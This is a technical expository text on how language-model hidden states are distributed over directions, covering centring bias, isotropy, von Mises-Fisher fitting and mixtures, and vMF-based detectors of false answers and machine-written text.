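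Centring a small sample on its own average biases the cosines between its vectors. The centred vectors sum to zero, so if they have equal lengths, the average cosine between pairs is −1/(n − 1), or −0.11 for ten vectors, regardless of the model. Computing the average on separate texts avoids this bias.

The reference texts should also resemble the texts under study. Suppose a sample has two tight clusters at right angles to each other. Subtracting the overall average makes them point in opposite directions, whatever their proportions, so their cosine goes from 0 to −1. An average from other texts would give a different angle. Centred cosines therefore describe the hidden states relative to a particular sample.

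Centring also moves the vectors off the unit sphere. If u is a unit vector and m is the average, with length R, the squared length of the centred vector is 1 − 2(u · m) + R². With R = 0.5, a token whose cosine to the mean direction is 0.5 has a centred length of 0.87, while one with a cosine of 0.9 has a centred length of 0.59. Rescaling the centred vectors to length 1 magnifies small differences between the tokens closest to the mean direction, including differences due to noise.

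### Human similarity judgements after removal

Timkey and van Schijndel tested the methods on four sets of word pairs that people had rated for similarity, covering 1,894 words and 4,577 pairs. They averaged each word's hidden states over 200 to 500 sentences and correlated the model's similarities with the human ratings. Standardising worked best, raising this correlation in every layer of every model except the early layers of BERT. Using ranks also raised it in all layers, though often by less.

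Centring alone helped most models but not the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. Removing seven components with all-but-the-top left the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 about as poor as before. Removing only the first component worked better for RoBERTa, but GPT-2's final layer did not improve significantly however many components were removed. After standardising, the later layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle layers or better, so the apparent loss of word meaning in the last layers came mostly from the way similarity was measured.

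The test is narrow, because it uses isolated words, with their hidden states averaged over contexts, in four models from 2018 and 2019. It shows that removing the shared direction makes cosine similarity more informative about meaning. The removal doesn't change the model's computation, so the test can't show whether the model would work better if its hidden states were spread more evenly across directions.

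### Training with a dispersion loss

Liu and colleagues tried to spread the directions during training. Their dispersion loss takes the angle θ between each pair of hidden states from the same passage and computes

log of the sum over all pairs of exp(−θ / (πτ))

where τ is a temperature that they set to 1. A pair with the same direction adds 1 to the sum, a perpendicular pair adds 0.61 and an opposite pair adds 0.37, so lowering the loss pushes the vectors apart. They applied it in all layers and added a tenth of it to the ordinary training loss.

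One set of experiments continued training four finished models on 200 million tokens of encyclopedia text, with three random seeds. The table gives the average score over ten language tasks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Before | After more ordinary training | After training with the dispersion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 34.4 | 35.0 | 35.6 |
| GPT-2 medium | 37.8 | 38.6 | 39.4 |
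| Qwen3 0.6B | 44.1 | 45.9 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 53.2 | 54.6 | 55.7 |

The dispersion loss added between 0.7 and 1.5 points in every model, and ordinary training on the same text accounts for about half of the total improvement. The gain may not come from spreading the directions. In GPT-2 small, periodically resetting the token embeddings scored 35.4, which wasn't statistically significantly different from the dispersion loss's score, although the resetting method wasn't designed to spread directions.

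Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3 0.6B from scratch on 156 billion tokens. The average score across ten tasks rose from 34.8 to 36.0, with six tasks better and four worse. One truthfulness test accounted for 7.4 of the 11.7 points gained in total, and without it the average gain is about 0.5. Several scores were close to guessing. Both versions scored below 16 per cent on OpenbookQA, a four-choice science test where guessing would give 25. Liu and colleagues report no spread across repeated runs for this experiment, so the gain is uncertain.

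These results are stronger than the near-zero gains that Meyer and Buys found when they penalised cosine similarity in the last layer of larger multilingual models. The difference may come from model size, the use of all layers or the tasks. Liu and colleagues leave larger models to future work, but the Pythia checkpoints suggest that size matters. Machina and Mercer found that, in the 70-million-parameter model, scores on all their downstream tasks fell during training as the unembedding matrix became more anisotropic. They found no consistent relation in the models with 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Even in the smallest model, the same change in training could have caused both the lower scores and the greater anisotropy.

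### Clusters, classifiers and the case for anisotropy

In *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, Mickus and Attieh (2024) argue that an evenly spread space can be undesirable. Good clusters require points with the same label to be close together and points with different labels to be far apart, whereas even spread, as they formulate it, requires all points to be far apart. A linear classifier, which scores each label by an inner product with the representation, works best when all points with the same label collapse to a single place. Training a classifier should therefore produce clusters and lower the IsoScore.

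They checked this by adjusting sentence and word vectors directly for 1,000 steps on four classification tasks. Cluster quality rose and IsoScore fell on every task. The correlation between the two ranged from −0.81 for sentiment to −0.98 for broad word categories. They measured only the vectors they were training, so the experiment shows the effect of the objective but doesn't test performance on new data.

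The proof does not establish its full claim because it drops the normalisation of the variances, and IsoScore depends only on their proportions. For example, four tight clusters at the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), have equal variance in both dimensions, so their IsoScore is 1 although the clusters are perfect. Clustering and isotropy do conflict when there are few labels. If the representations for each label collapse to a single point, k labels can span at most k − 1 dimensions. With two labels, as in the sentiment task, and d = 384, all the variance lies along one line and the IsoScore is 0.

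A language model's output layer is also a linear classifier, with one label per vocabulary item. It has far more labels than dimensions (128,256 against 4,096 in Llama 3 8B), so the argument doesn't prevent its hidden states from being both clustered and evenly spread. Uneven token frequencies may still favour some directions. Mickus and Attieh say their reasoning doesn't yet cover networks with several non-linear layers, and they only conjecture that the output vectors of such classifiers tend to be anisotropic.

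William Rudman and Carsten Eickhoff (2024) provide more direct evidence that anisotropy can help. According to Mickus and Attieh's summary of that work, adjusting models' anisotropy during fine-tuning improved results on a wide range of tasks. Bernas and colleagues add that this kind of training can favour keeping or increasing anisotropy. Other studies that Mickus and Attieh review found gains from isotropy in cross-language tasks and document retrieval.

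They suggest that the type of task explains the split. Classification benefits from clusters, while retrieval and similarity tests need finely graded rankings. Clusters disrupt these rankings because the cosine jumps from one cluster to the next. But Sara Rajaee and Mohammad Taher Pilehvar (2021) found that enforcing isotropy hurt performance on sentence similarity, a ranking task, when they fine-tuned a model on sentence pairs. Mickus and Attieh conjecture that the model had solved the task by sorting sentences into clusters.

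## Fitting and testing a distribution over directions

Two sets of hidden states can have the same mean direction and the same R but very different shapes. Researchers can test for a particular shape by fitting a probability distribution over directions and comparing it with the data. They usually choose the von Mises-Fisher (vMF) distribution, which is bell-shaped around a single mean direction. Its only parameters are that direction and the concentration κ. A κ large enough to cluster directions tightly in three dimensions produces almost no clustering in 4096.

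### The von Mises-Fisher density

The vMF distribution gives a unit vector u the density

f(u) = C_d(κ) · exp(κ μ · u)

Here μ is the mean direction, also a unit vector, so μ · u is the cosine similarity between u and μ. The concentration κ is zero or positive, and larger values pull the directions closer to μ. The factor C_d(κ) makes the density integrate to 1 over the sphere:

C_d(κ) = κ^(d/2 − 1) / ((2π)^(d/2) · I_{d/2−1}(κ))

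where I_ν is the modified Bessel function of the first kind of order ν, a standard function that mathematicians define by an infinite series.

The density depends on u only through its cosine with μ, so all directions at the same angle from μ are equally likely. The distribution is uniform when κ = 0. *Fisher's Legacy of Directional Statistics, and Beyond to Statistics on Manifolds* (2024) explains that for large κ it approaches a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction around μ. Paul Langevin used a form of the distribution in his 1905 theory of magnetism, and Ronald Fisher studied the case of the ordinary sphere in 1953.

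How large κ must be depends on d. In three dimensions, κ = 100 gives an R of 0.99, and most directions lie within 10 degrees of μ. In 4096 dimensions, the same κ gives an R of 0.024, which is almost uniform. The reason is visible in the density of the cosine t = μ · u, which follows from an integral in *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026):

p(t) ∝ (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2) · exp(κt)

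The first factor is proportional to the surface of the sphere that lies at cosine t. In high dimensions nearly all of it lies close to t = 0. For d = 4096, there is about 10^256 times less surface at t = 0.5 than at t = 0. The exponential factor has to outweigh this difference before directions can gather at t = 0.5. Setting the derivative of log p(t) to zero shows where the two factors balance:

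κ = (d − 3) · t / (1 − t²)

The κ needed for a given cosine therefore grows in proportion to d.

### Estimating the mean direction and κ

The maximum-likelihood estimate of μ is the mean direction of the sample. The estimate of κ is the value at which the distribution's own mean resultant length equals the observed R:

A_d(κ) = I_{d/2}(κ) / I_{d/2−1}(κ) = R

No simple formula solves this equation for κ exactly. The usual approximation comes from Banerjee, Dhillon and colleagues (2005), in *Clustering on the Unit Hypersphere using von Mises-Fisher Distributions*, who wanted to cluster data such as text documents and gene measurements:

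κ ≈ R(d − R²) / (1 − R²)

For large d, this is nearly the same as the balance equation above with t = R. At d = 4096 and R = 0.5, it gives 2,730.5, while the exact solution is 2,730.4.

There is also a more intuitive reading of κ. On average, a share 1 − R² of each unit vector's squared length lies outside the mean direction. It spreads evenly over the other d − 1 dimensions, which gives each of them a variance s² of about (1 − R²)/d. The formula then becomes

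κ ≈ R / s²

For R = 0.5 and d = 4096, s² is 0.000183 and the ratio is again about 2,730. A large κ thus reflects a small variance per dimension. In thousands of dimensions, a vMF distribution has this small variance even when its directions lie 60 degrees from the mean.

*Unbiased estimation of squared concentration in the Fisher-von Mises-Langevin distribution* (2026) shows that κ² has an unbiased estimator, but every estimator of κ is biased for at least some values of κ. This is because an estimator's expected value changes smoothly with the vector κμ, while κ, the length of that vector, has a kink at zero, as |x| does. The bias matters most for small samples and weak concentration.

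### Bessel functions in thousands of dimensions

The formula for κ doesn't use Bessel functions, but computing the density requires one. At d = 4096 the density includes I_2047(κ), which is about 10^864 for κ = 2,730 and about 10^−4460 for κ = 10. Both values are outside the range of 64-bit floating-point numbers, whose maximum is about 10^308, so a direct calculation returns infinity for the first and zero for the second.

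Numerical libraries also offer a scaled version, I_ν(κ) · exp(−κ). At κ = 2,730 this is about 10^−322, which a 64-bit number can hold to only one or two significant digits. *Matching Normalizing Flows and Probability Paths on Manifolds* (2022) describes a related problem in its appendix. The logarithm of the scaled function was stable, but the ratio of Bessel functions in its derivative was not, so the calculation approximates the ratio. Training a network through a vMF density requires that derivative.

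A reliable remedy is to compute the logarithm directly. *Hybrid Orthogonal Projection and Estimation (HOPE)* (2015) does this with an expansion for Bessel functions of large order, whose leading terms are

log I_ν(κ) ≈ w + ν · log(κ / (ν + w)) − ½ log(2πw), with w = √(ν² + κ²)

At ν = 2047 the error is below 0.0001. The approximation improves as d grows, so it works best in the high dimensions where the direct calculation fails. *Accurate Computation of the Logarithm of Modified Bessel Functions on GPUs* (2024) provides a stable general routine and argues that earlier researchers made their own approximations because they lacked one.

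Some of those approximations have a narrow range. *A Non-isotropic Probabilistic Take on Proxy-based Deep Metric Learning* (2022) fits a quadratic to log C_d(κ) for κ between 10 and 50. For d = 512 the result is

log C_512(κ) ≈ 868 − 0.0002662κ − 0.0009685κ²

The last coefficient is close to 1/(2d) = 0.00098, the value from a series expansion around κ = 0, so the fit is sound within its range, but it is unsuitable for κ in the thousands.

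Many applications don't need to compute C_d(κ). It cancels when two classes share the same κ, as in the detectors of Park and colleagues and of Liang and Li. It is needed to compare groups with different κ or to compute the likelihood of held-out data.

### Three values of κ at d = 4096

| Case | R | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Large sample with an average cosine of 0.25 | 0.5 | about 2,730 |
| κ as Park and colleagues set it | about 0.0024 | 10 |
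| 32 uniformly random directions, without correction | 0.18 | about 750 |

The first row is an ordinary fit, with a κ in the thousands even though the shared direction accounts for only a quarter of the squared length.

Park and colleagues chose κ = 10 from the values 0.1, 1, 5, 10 and 100 because it gave good results on a set of questions about common misconceptions. It cannot be a fitted concentration, because a vMF distribution with κ = 10 in 4096 dimensions is so close to uniform that detecting its mean direction with reasonable confidence would take more than 7,000 independent hidden states. Even κ = 100 implies an R of only 0.024.

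In their method κ works as a softmax temperature. They compute the probability that a hidden state u belongs to class c, true or false answers, as

p(c | u) = exp(κ μ_c · u) / (sum of exp(κ μ_c′ · u) over both classes)

This follows from Bayes' rule if both classes have vMF distributions with the same κ and are equally common. κ determines how strongly a difference in cosines affects the probability. If u's cosine with one class mean is 0.01 higher than with the other, κ = 10 gives that class a probability of 52.5 per cent, while κ = 2,730 gives it odds of about 700 billion to one. A small κ makes practical sense because training on such extreme probabilities would be difficult, as examples on the correct side of the boundary would contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

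Liang and Li keep the two roles apart by training with a temperature-like parameter β = 2.5, which they state is distinct from the concentration κ. κ has a third role in *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025), which teaches an image generator a new word by adjusting the direction of its embedding, with a vMF distribution around an ordinary word such as "dog" as the prior. Here κ sets how strongly each training step pulls the new word towards the ordinary one. Kim, Park and colleagues chose κ = 0.0001 by grid search because estimating it was not straightforward. One can find out which kind of κ a paper uses by converting it to R and comparing the result with the measured R.

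The 32 random directions have a true κ of 0, so the estimate of 750 comes entirely from the small-sample bias of R. For n random directions, the uncorrected κ is about d/√n, which is still 130 for 1,000 directions. The relative bias is smaller when the vectors share a real direction. With 32 vectors and a true R of 0.5, the estimated κ is about 2,950 instead of 2,730.

Using the corrected average cosine c and setting R = √c removes most of the bias, but a small sample still can't distinguish weak concentration from none. For 32 random directions, c has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.0007. A sample one standard deviation above zero gives R = 0.026 and κ of about 110. Anyone reporting κ should therefore also give the sample size and the κ that random directions would produce at that size.

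The Rayleigh test, standard in directional statistics, checks whether there is a mean direction at all. If the directions are uniform, n · d · R² has a mean of d and a standard deviation of about √(2d), which is 4096 ± 91 for d = 4096. With 32 vectors, R should then be about 0.177, with a standard deviation of 0.002. An R of 0.185 would be clear evidence of a shared direction, although most of that value would be bias from the small sample.

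### What a good fit should look like

The formula for κ returns a number for any set of directions, whether or not they resemble a vMF distribution. Testing the fit means checking properties that the formula didn't use. The vMF distribution makes strict claims about these properties in high dimensions. For the cosine to the mean direction, the standard deviation is about

(1 − R²) / √(d(1 + R²))

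which is 0.0105 for R = 0.5 and d = 4096. Nearly every hidden state would have to lie between 58.6 and 61.4 degrees from the mean direction.

| Quantity | vMF distribution with R = 0.5, d = 4096 |
|---|---|
| Cosine to the mean direction | 0.500 ± 0.0105 |
| Cosine between two independent hidden states | 0.250 ± 0.014 |
| Standard deviation along any direction perpendicular to the mean | 0.0135 |
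| Principal components needed for 98% of the variance | about 4,010 |

The last two rows express the same property, equal spread in all directions around the mean. The cosines to the mean are not enough to test it. Suppose every hidden state has a cosine of exactly 0.5 to the mean, but the components perpendicular to the mean lie in only 100 dimensions. The histogram of cosines to the mean is then a single spike, even narrower than a vMF distribution allows, and does not show the uneven spread. The uneven spread can be detected from the eigenvalue spectrum or from the cosines between pairs, which still average 0.25 but have a standard deviation of 0.075, more than five times the vMF value.

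Outlier dimensions whose values vary cause the opposite pattern. In the earlier example, every norm was 64, and one coordinate was 4 in half the hidden states and 60 in the other half. Normalizing turns these values into 0.06 and 0.94. Their average, and therefore R, is 0.5, which gives a fitted κ of 2,730. But the cosines to the mean direction have a standard deviation of 0.44, about 42 times what this κ implies, and no hidden state is near the predicted 60 degrees from it. A constant outlier is compatible with a vMF distribution because it only moves the mean direction onto one axis.

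Real models differ greatly in this respect. In the comparison by Holmström and colleagues, the number of principal components needed was not far below the vMF value for OPT-6.7B, but only two for Qwen3 8B. They measured vectors with their original lengths and outside the final layer, so these counts don't test the fit for final hidden states, but they do show that equal spread can't be assumed.

Comparing the observed spread with the vMF value also gives a useful measure of the misfit. Solving the formula for d yields the number of dimensions in which a vMF distribution would have the observed standard deviation:

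effective d = (1 − R²)² / ((1 + R²) · variance of the cosines)

If R is 0.5 and the cosines to the mean have a standard deviation of 0.05, the effective d is 180 and κ is about 120 instead of 2,730. This matters for classification because κ, which is R divided by the variance per dimension, gives correct odds between two classes only if the variance along the line between their means equals the average variance. If the variance there is ten times higher, the κ that gives correct odds is ten times smaller. Uneven spread is one reason a small tuned κ could work better than a fitted one, though Park and colleagues didn't test this.

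The test starts by estimating μ and R on one half of the texts. The next step is to compute the cosines to μ and between pairs on the other half, using one hidden state per text or only pairs from different texts. The last step is to simulate the same number of vectors from the fitted distribution and compare the histograms. Each simulated vector is tμ + √(1 − t²) · w, where t is a cosine drawn from p(t) and w is a random unit vector perpendicular to μ. The simulation includes the effects of a small sample, such as the uneven eigenvalues that even perfect vMF data would show.

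The textbook chi-squared approximation for testing a vMF fit is accurate only when κ is far larger than d. *MARGIN* (2026), a paper about detecting software vulnerabilities, derives the limit in which 2κ(1 − t) follows a chi-squared distribution with d − 1 degrees of freedom as κ goes to infinity. At R = 0.5 and d = 4096, 2κ(1 − t) is about 2,730 on average, while the chi-squared distribution has a mean of 4,095, so a test using the approximation would reject data that came from a vMF distribution.

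Even a correct significance test has limited value. With 1,000 independent vectors, the relative error in a standard deviation is about 2 per cent, so a spread of 0.0115 instead of 0.0105 would lead to a clear rejection. Hidden states of real models will almost certainly fail a test this sensitive, so the size of the discrepancy is more informative than the p-value.

The result also depends on whether the hidden states are recorded before or after the gain. Even if the directions before the gain follow a vMF distribution exactly, unequal gains scale each coordinate's variance by a different factor, so the directions after the gain no longer have equal spread.

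### Liang and Li's single-peaked histograms

Direct evidence for a vMF shape in language models is scarce. Liang and Li provide some with single-peaked histograms of the cosines between text vectors and class means. Their estimates of κ were also stable across the four kinds of writing and similar for human and machine texts, so they used vMF distributions with one shared κ.

At a fixed d, the estimate of κ depends on R alone, so a stable κ means only that R was stable. This isn't evidence for the vMF shape, because four separate clusters and a single cloud with the same R have the same estimated κ. The stability does justify sharing one κ between the classes, which makes the normalising constants cancel.

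The histograms test more, but they reduce thousands of dimensions to one. Clusters at equal distances from the mean produce one peak, as the section on measuring concentration explained. The projection also doesn't show whether the spread is equal in the other directions. Its width is useful evidence, though, because each κ implies a specific width. Liang and Li draw dashed curves over the histograms and describe them as estimated densities. A close match supports the vMF width if these are the densities that the fitted κ implies, but not if they are smoothed versions of the histograms, which would match whatever the distribution.

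Averaging also makes a single peak more likely in the histograms. Each vector is the average of hundreds of hidden states from eight layers, and averages tend towards a bell curve whatever the distribution of the individual values. If tokens fell into four clusters in roughly the same proportions in every text, the hidden states would have four peaks, but the text averages would have only one. The histograms therefore support the detector's single-peaked model of text averages, but they do not establish how individual final hidden states are distributed.

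### Mixtures of vMF distributions

When the directions form several clusters, the natural extension is a mixture, a weighted sum of K vMF distributions, each with its own mean direction and κ. Researchers usually fit it with the expectation–maximisation algorithm, which alternately updates the cluster probabilities and the parameters. It computes the probability that each vector belongs to each component, given the current parameters. It then recomputes each component's weight, mean direction, R and κ with the formulas above, weighting each vector by its probability of belonging to that component.

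Large values of κ make this algorithm behave almost like a hard assignment. At κ = 2,730, a difference of 0.01 in cosine gives odds of 700 billion to one, so nearly every vector belongs wholly to one component from the start, and the result can depend heavily on the starting directions. Kobayashi, Murayama and Izumi (2026) point out in *vMF Sentence LDA* that the normalising constant C_d(κ) also acts as a separate bias for each component, because its logarithm falls at a rate of A_d(κ) as κ increases. Raising a component's κ from 2,730 to 2,800 lowers this logarithm by about 35, so the component's density rises for vectors whose cosine to its mean is above roughly 0.5 and falls for the rest.

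The bias of R affects small components. A component that happens to collect 32 unrelated vectors gets a κ of at least 750 and looks like a cluster. *Von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model with Dynamic Shrinkage for Realistic Test-Time Transduction* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in image classification, where a batch may contain few examples of a class. Its method pulls each class's average towards a fixed anchor and gives the class's own data a weight of n/(n + α), where n is the number of examples and α is the anchor strength. With an anchor of zero and α = 96, R for the 32 unrelated vectors falls to a quarter of its value and κ falls to about 180. The paper's method uses a more informative anchor, the embedding of the class name, and adjusts the strength to the data.

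*Estimation of the number of clusters on d-dimensional sphere* (2020) proposes a method for choosing the number of components, assuming the data come from a vMF mixture. If the true clusters are elongated, the mixture will approximate each one with several round components, so the estimated number will depend on the clusters' shape as well as how many there are.

### An example from image-text models

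Unlike a language model, CLIP has one network for images and one for texts, and its training makes the embeddings of matching pairs similar in cosine. In *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted separate vMF mixtures to CLIP's image and text embeddings. They first whitened the embeddings using the mean and covariance of a reference set, such as 5,000 image–caption examples, then rescaled them to length 1.

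Whitening removes the shared direction and the uneven overall spread, so a single vMF distribution fitted afterwards would have a κ near 0 on the reference data. The mixture can describe only the clusters that remain, and Yu and colleagues interpret each of its components as a concept.

They used the model to recognise inputs unlike the reference data, and measured the share of unusual inputs it wrongly accepts when it accepts 95 per cent of normal ones. They report that this share fell from 67.8 to 48.0 per cent on a standard image collection, and from 75.1 to 33.5 per cent on rare concepts. They argue that a single bell curve gives low likelihood to rare but valid concepts because they lie far from the overall mean, whereas a mixture can have components for them.

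The vMF mixture has several components and uses a vector's direction instead of its length. The single normal distribution it is compared with has equal variance in every direction after whitening, so its likelihood depends only on length. An improvement could come from either difference. Fitting a normal mixture to the same whitened vectors would separate the two.

The procedure doesn't apply directly to language models. CLIP's embeddings belong on a sphere by design because its training objective is defined on cosines. Whitening 4096-dimensional hidden states would also require far more than 5,000 reference vectors.

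### Kent, Bingham and normal distributions

The Kent distribution allows unequal spread around a mean. It multiplies the vMF density by terms that stretch it along some directions perpendicular to the mean and shrink it along others, so contours of equal density become ellipses instead of circles. The Bingham distribution has a density proportional to exp(u · Au), where A is a symmetric matrix. It gives u and −u the same density, so its R is always 0, and it suits data with a preferred axis but no preferred sign along it. It could describe centred hidden states, but not a set of directions with R = 0.5.

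| Model | Free parameters at d = 4096 | Shape it can describe |
|---|---|---|
| vMF | 4,096 | one round cluster |
| Mixture of 50 vMF | 204,849 | several round clusters |
| Normal, 40 main directions plus equal noise | about 168,000 | one cluster with uneven spread |
| Kent | 8,390,655 | one cluster with uneven spread |
| Bingham | 8,390,655 | uneven spread without a mean direction |
| Normal, full covariance | 8,394,752 | one cluster with any covariance |

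The Kent and Bingham distributions are useful in three dimensions, where each has five parameters. Their normalising constants have no simple formula, and their general forms need millions of parameters at the size of hidden states. They are practical there only with restrictions, such as allowing unequal spread along a few dozen directions and equal spread along the rest.

A normal distribution on centred vectors can do the same job with ordinary tools. Principal component analysis finds the main directions and their variances, and the model treats the remaining variance as equal noise in all directions. The density needs no Bessel functions. In high dimensions, it hardly matters that a normal distribution also puts probability off the sphere, provided the spread is even. For example, a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the vMF distribution with R = 0.5 produces vectors whose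 norms vary by about 1 per cent around 1, so the two models are almost the same. The choice between equal and unequal spread therefore matters more than the choice between the sphere and flat space.

The objection is stronger when one direction dominates. In the example with the varying outlier, a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.44 along the outlier's axis would place about one vector in eight beyond 1, which is impossible for a unit vector. The outlier has two values, so a mixture of two components fits it much better.

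More flexible models also need more data. Kobayashi and colleagues compared vMF and normal distributions on sentence embeddings with 384 or 768 dimensions, in a topic model that represents each topic as a distribution over embeddings. At 768 dimensions, a full covariance matrix has 295,296 entries to estimate per topic, while a vMF distribution has 768 parameters. The vMF version had the best average rank among nine models when they used the topics to classify documents into fine categories, and it trained about a hundred times faster than the normal version. They attribute the normal version's poorer results to its covariance matrices. The comparison is weak evidence about a normal distribution with only a few main directions, which is between the two in flexibility.

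A natural way to choose among models on the sphere is by held-out likelihood, fitting each model on some texts and comparing the average log density on others. This doesn't work directly between a vMF and a normal distribution, because a vMF density is per unit of surface area and a normal density is per unit of volume. Those two can instead be compared by simulating vectors from each and checking which better reproduces the observed histogram of pairwise cosines, or by testing each on the task for which the researcher needs the model.

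A single vMF distribution is a good choice when the sample is small, when the spread test gives an effective d close to the real d, or when the application needs only the mean direction. A mixture is better when the histogram of pairwise cosines has several peaks. If there is one peak but the spread is far too wide, a normal distribution with a few main directions is better.

### A feature as a distribution over directions

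Researchers often describe a feature of a text, such as its language or whether a statement is true, as a single direction in a model's hidden states. They might estimate this direction as the difference between the average hidden states of two groups of texts, and measure the feature's strength by a hidden state's inner product with it. A fuller description treats the hidden states of texts that have the feature as samples from a distribution, with a mean direction and a spread that can differ between features.

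In high dimensions, the mean direction is not a typical example of the feature. With R = 0.5 and d = 4096, the vMF density is highest at μ, but practically no hidden states lie within 45 degrees of it because that region covers so little of the sphere's surface. Researchers sometimes add a vector along μ to a model's hidden states to strengthen a feature, but this vector is unlike any of the hidden states used to estimate μ.

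The spread also determines whether two classes can be told apart. If their mean directions are 5 degrees apart and both have R = 0.5, the averages of their unit vectors are 0.044 apart. Under vMF distributions at d = 4096, the standard deviation along the line between the averages is 0.0135, so they are 3.2 standard deviations apart and the best linear classifier would be wrong about 5 per cent of the time. If the angle is the same but the spread along that line is what a vMF distribution would have in 180 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.065 and the error rises to about 37 per cent.

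Unlike a fixed direction, a distribution can also be used to estimate properties of a single hidden state, such as how unusual it is for its class. These estimates are more sensitive to a poor fit than the mean direction is. An error in the spread doesn't affect the estimated mean direction, but it can change the odds between classes by many orders of magnitude.

Some features have no useful mean direction. If the hidden states for the twelve months were evenly spaced around a circle, then after subtracting their mean, R would be 0 and a single vMF distribution fitted to them would be uniform, despite their regular arrangement. A mixture with one component per month would describe their positions but would have no parameter for their order.

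## Classifying texts by their mean directions

Two recent detectors use the vMF distribution to classify texts. Park and colleagues try to recognise false answers to questions, and Liang and Li try to recognise machine-written text. Both methods give each class a mean direction and assign a new text to the class whose mean direction is closer. Both also add a learned vector inside the network before they read the hidden states, so the directions they classify aren't those of the unmodified model.

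### A linear score from two mean directions

Two equally common vMF classes with the same κ give a softmax over cosines, as the previous section explained. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities, the log-likelihood ratio, is simpler. The constant C_d(κ) cancels, so for mean directions μ₀ and μ₁ and a unit vector u only the difference of the exponents remains:

log-likelihood ratio = κ (μ₁ − μ₀) · u

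The score is linear in u and depends only on the component of u along the difference between the two mean directions. For example, if μ₀ is (1, 0), μ₁ is (0.6, 0.8) and u is (0.8, 0.6), the cosines are 0.8 and 0.96, which differ by 0.16. With κ = 10, the log-likelihood ratio is 1.6 and class 1 has a probability of 83 per cent. If one class were more common, the score would gain a constant, which would move the threshold between the classes without changing the direction.

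The score does not depend on the component of u along the sum of the mean directions, since (μ₁ − μ₀) · (μ₁ + μ₀) = 1 − 1 = 0. A strong shared direction therefore has no direct effect on the classification, although it leaves less of each unit vector's length for the differences between classes. If the classes do not have equal κ, the log-likelihood ratio is (κ₁μ₁ − κ₀μ₀) · u plus a constant. It is still linear in u, but it also depends on the shared component.

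A classifier of this form can work well even if the vMF model is false. Two normal distributions with the same variance in every direction also give a log-likelihood ratio that is linear along the difference of their means. Multiplying two vMF densities by any shared function of u also keeps the ratio linear, as long as their normalising constants stay equal. Good accuracy only requires the classes to separate along one line, so it is almost no evidence about their shape in the other 4,095 dimensions.

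AUROC, the usual accuracy measure, is even less sensitive to the model. It is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one class scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, so 50 per cent is chance and 100 per cent is perfect. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, changing κ after training does not affect it, and neither does any other increasing transformation of the score.

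### How the Truthfulness Separator Vector works

Park and colleagues call their method the Truthfulness Separator Vector (TSV). The language model first answers a question as usual. The detector then runs the question and answer through the model again and adds 5v to the hidden state of every token at one intermediate layer, where v is a learned vector of d numbers. Early layers worked best, such as layer 9 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B on one dataset. The layers after the chosen one process the changed states with their original weights. The detector then takes the last token's final hidden state and rescales it to length 1.

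Adding the same vector to every text can separate true answers from false ones only because the later layers are non-linear. If they were linear, the addition would shift every output by the same amount.

Training starts from a random v, two random class means and a small set of answers labelled true or false. At each step, the softmax formula with κ = 10 gives the probability of each answer's correct label, and gradient descent changes v to raise it. The class means don't follow the gradient. Each one moves slightly towards the average r̄_c of the current unit vectors in its class:

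μ_c ← 0.99 μ_c + 0.01 r̄_c, rescaled to length 1

After 20 passes through the labelled answers, a second stage adds unlabelled ones. Park and colleagues estimate their labels with optimal transport, which finds the best overall assignment subject to fixed class sizes. They take the class proportions from the labelled answers, so if 40 per cent of those are false, 40 per cent of the unlabelled answers must be labelled false. Giving each answer the label of the closer class mean instead could put far too many answers in one class.

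The calculation, known as the Sinkhorn algorithm, raises each predicted probability to the power 1/0.05 = 20, then alternately rescales the rows and columns of the table for three rounds to make the totals fit. The power makes the labels nearly definite, turning odds of 1.5 to 1 into about 3,300 to 1 before the rescaling. The method then keeps the 128 answers whose guessed labels agree best with the model's probabilities, adds them to the labelled set and trains for another 20 passes. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions from people and models, about 95 per cent of the 128 guessed labels were correct.

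### Detecting false answers with 32 labelled examples

Park and colleagues tested the method on TruthfulQA, trivia questions (TriviaQA), science questions (SciQ) and real search queries (NQ Open). They used 32 labelled answers for TruthfulQA and 64 for each of the others. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. The first row uses the perplexity of the model's own answer. HaloScope (Xuefeng Du and colleagues, 2024) uses unlabelled data to search for a subspace of the hidden states that reveals false answers. SAPLMA (Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, 2023) trains a small neural network on hidden states, with a label for every training answer.

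| Method | Training labels | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | none | 71.4 | 76.3 | 52.6 | 50.3 |
| HaloScope | none | 70.6 | 76.2 | 76.1 | 62.7 |
| SAPLMA | all | 78.2 | 83.7 | 77.3 | 62.8 |
| Class means without v | 32 or 64 | 52.2 | 50.8 | 54.1 | 50.8 |
| TSV, first stage only | 32 or 64 | 80.9 | 80.8 | 82.0 | 71.2 |
| TSV | 32 or 64 | 84.2 | 84.0 | 85.8 | 76.1 |
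| TSV | all | 85.5 | 87.2 | 88.6 | 78.0 |

With 32 labels, TSV scored within 1.3 points of the version trained on every label and 6 points above SAPLMA. On Qwen 2.5 7B, it beat SAPLMA on three of the four datasets but scored lower on TriviaQA (79.8 versus 82.0). With Llama, a vector trained on TruthfulQA still reached 79.8 on TriviaQA, which suggests that it captures more than the style of one dataset.

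Park and colleagues used more than the reported 32 labels, because they also chose the layer and other settings by AUROC on 100 labelled validation answers. The differences on TruthfulQA are less certain than they appear. The reported spread of 0.2 points measures only the variation across three random training seeds. The test set has about 204 answers, and if half of them are false, the choice of test questions alone gives an AUROC of 84 a standard error of nearly 3 points. The 1.3-point gap to full labelling is therefore uninformative, but the advantage over SAPLMA is more credible because it recurs on other datasets.

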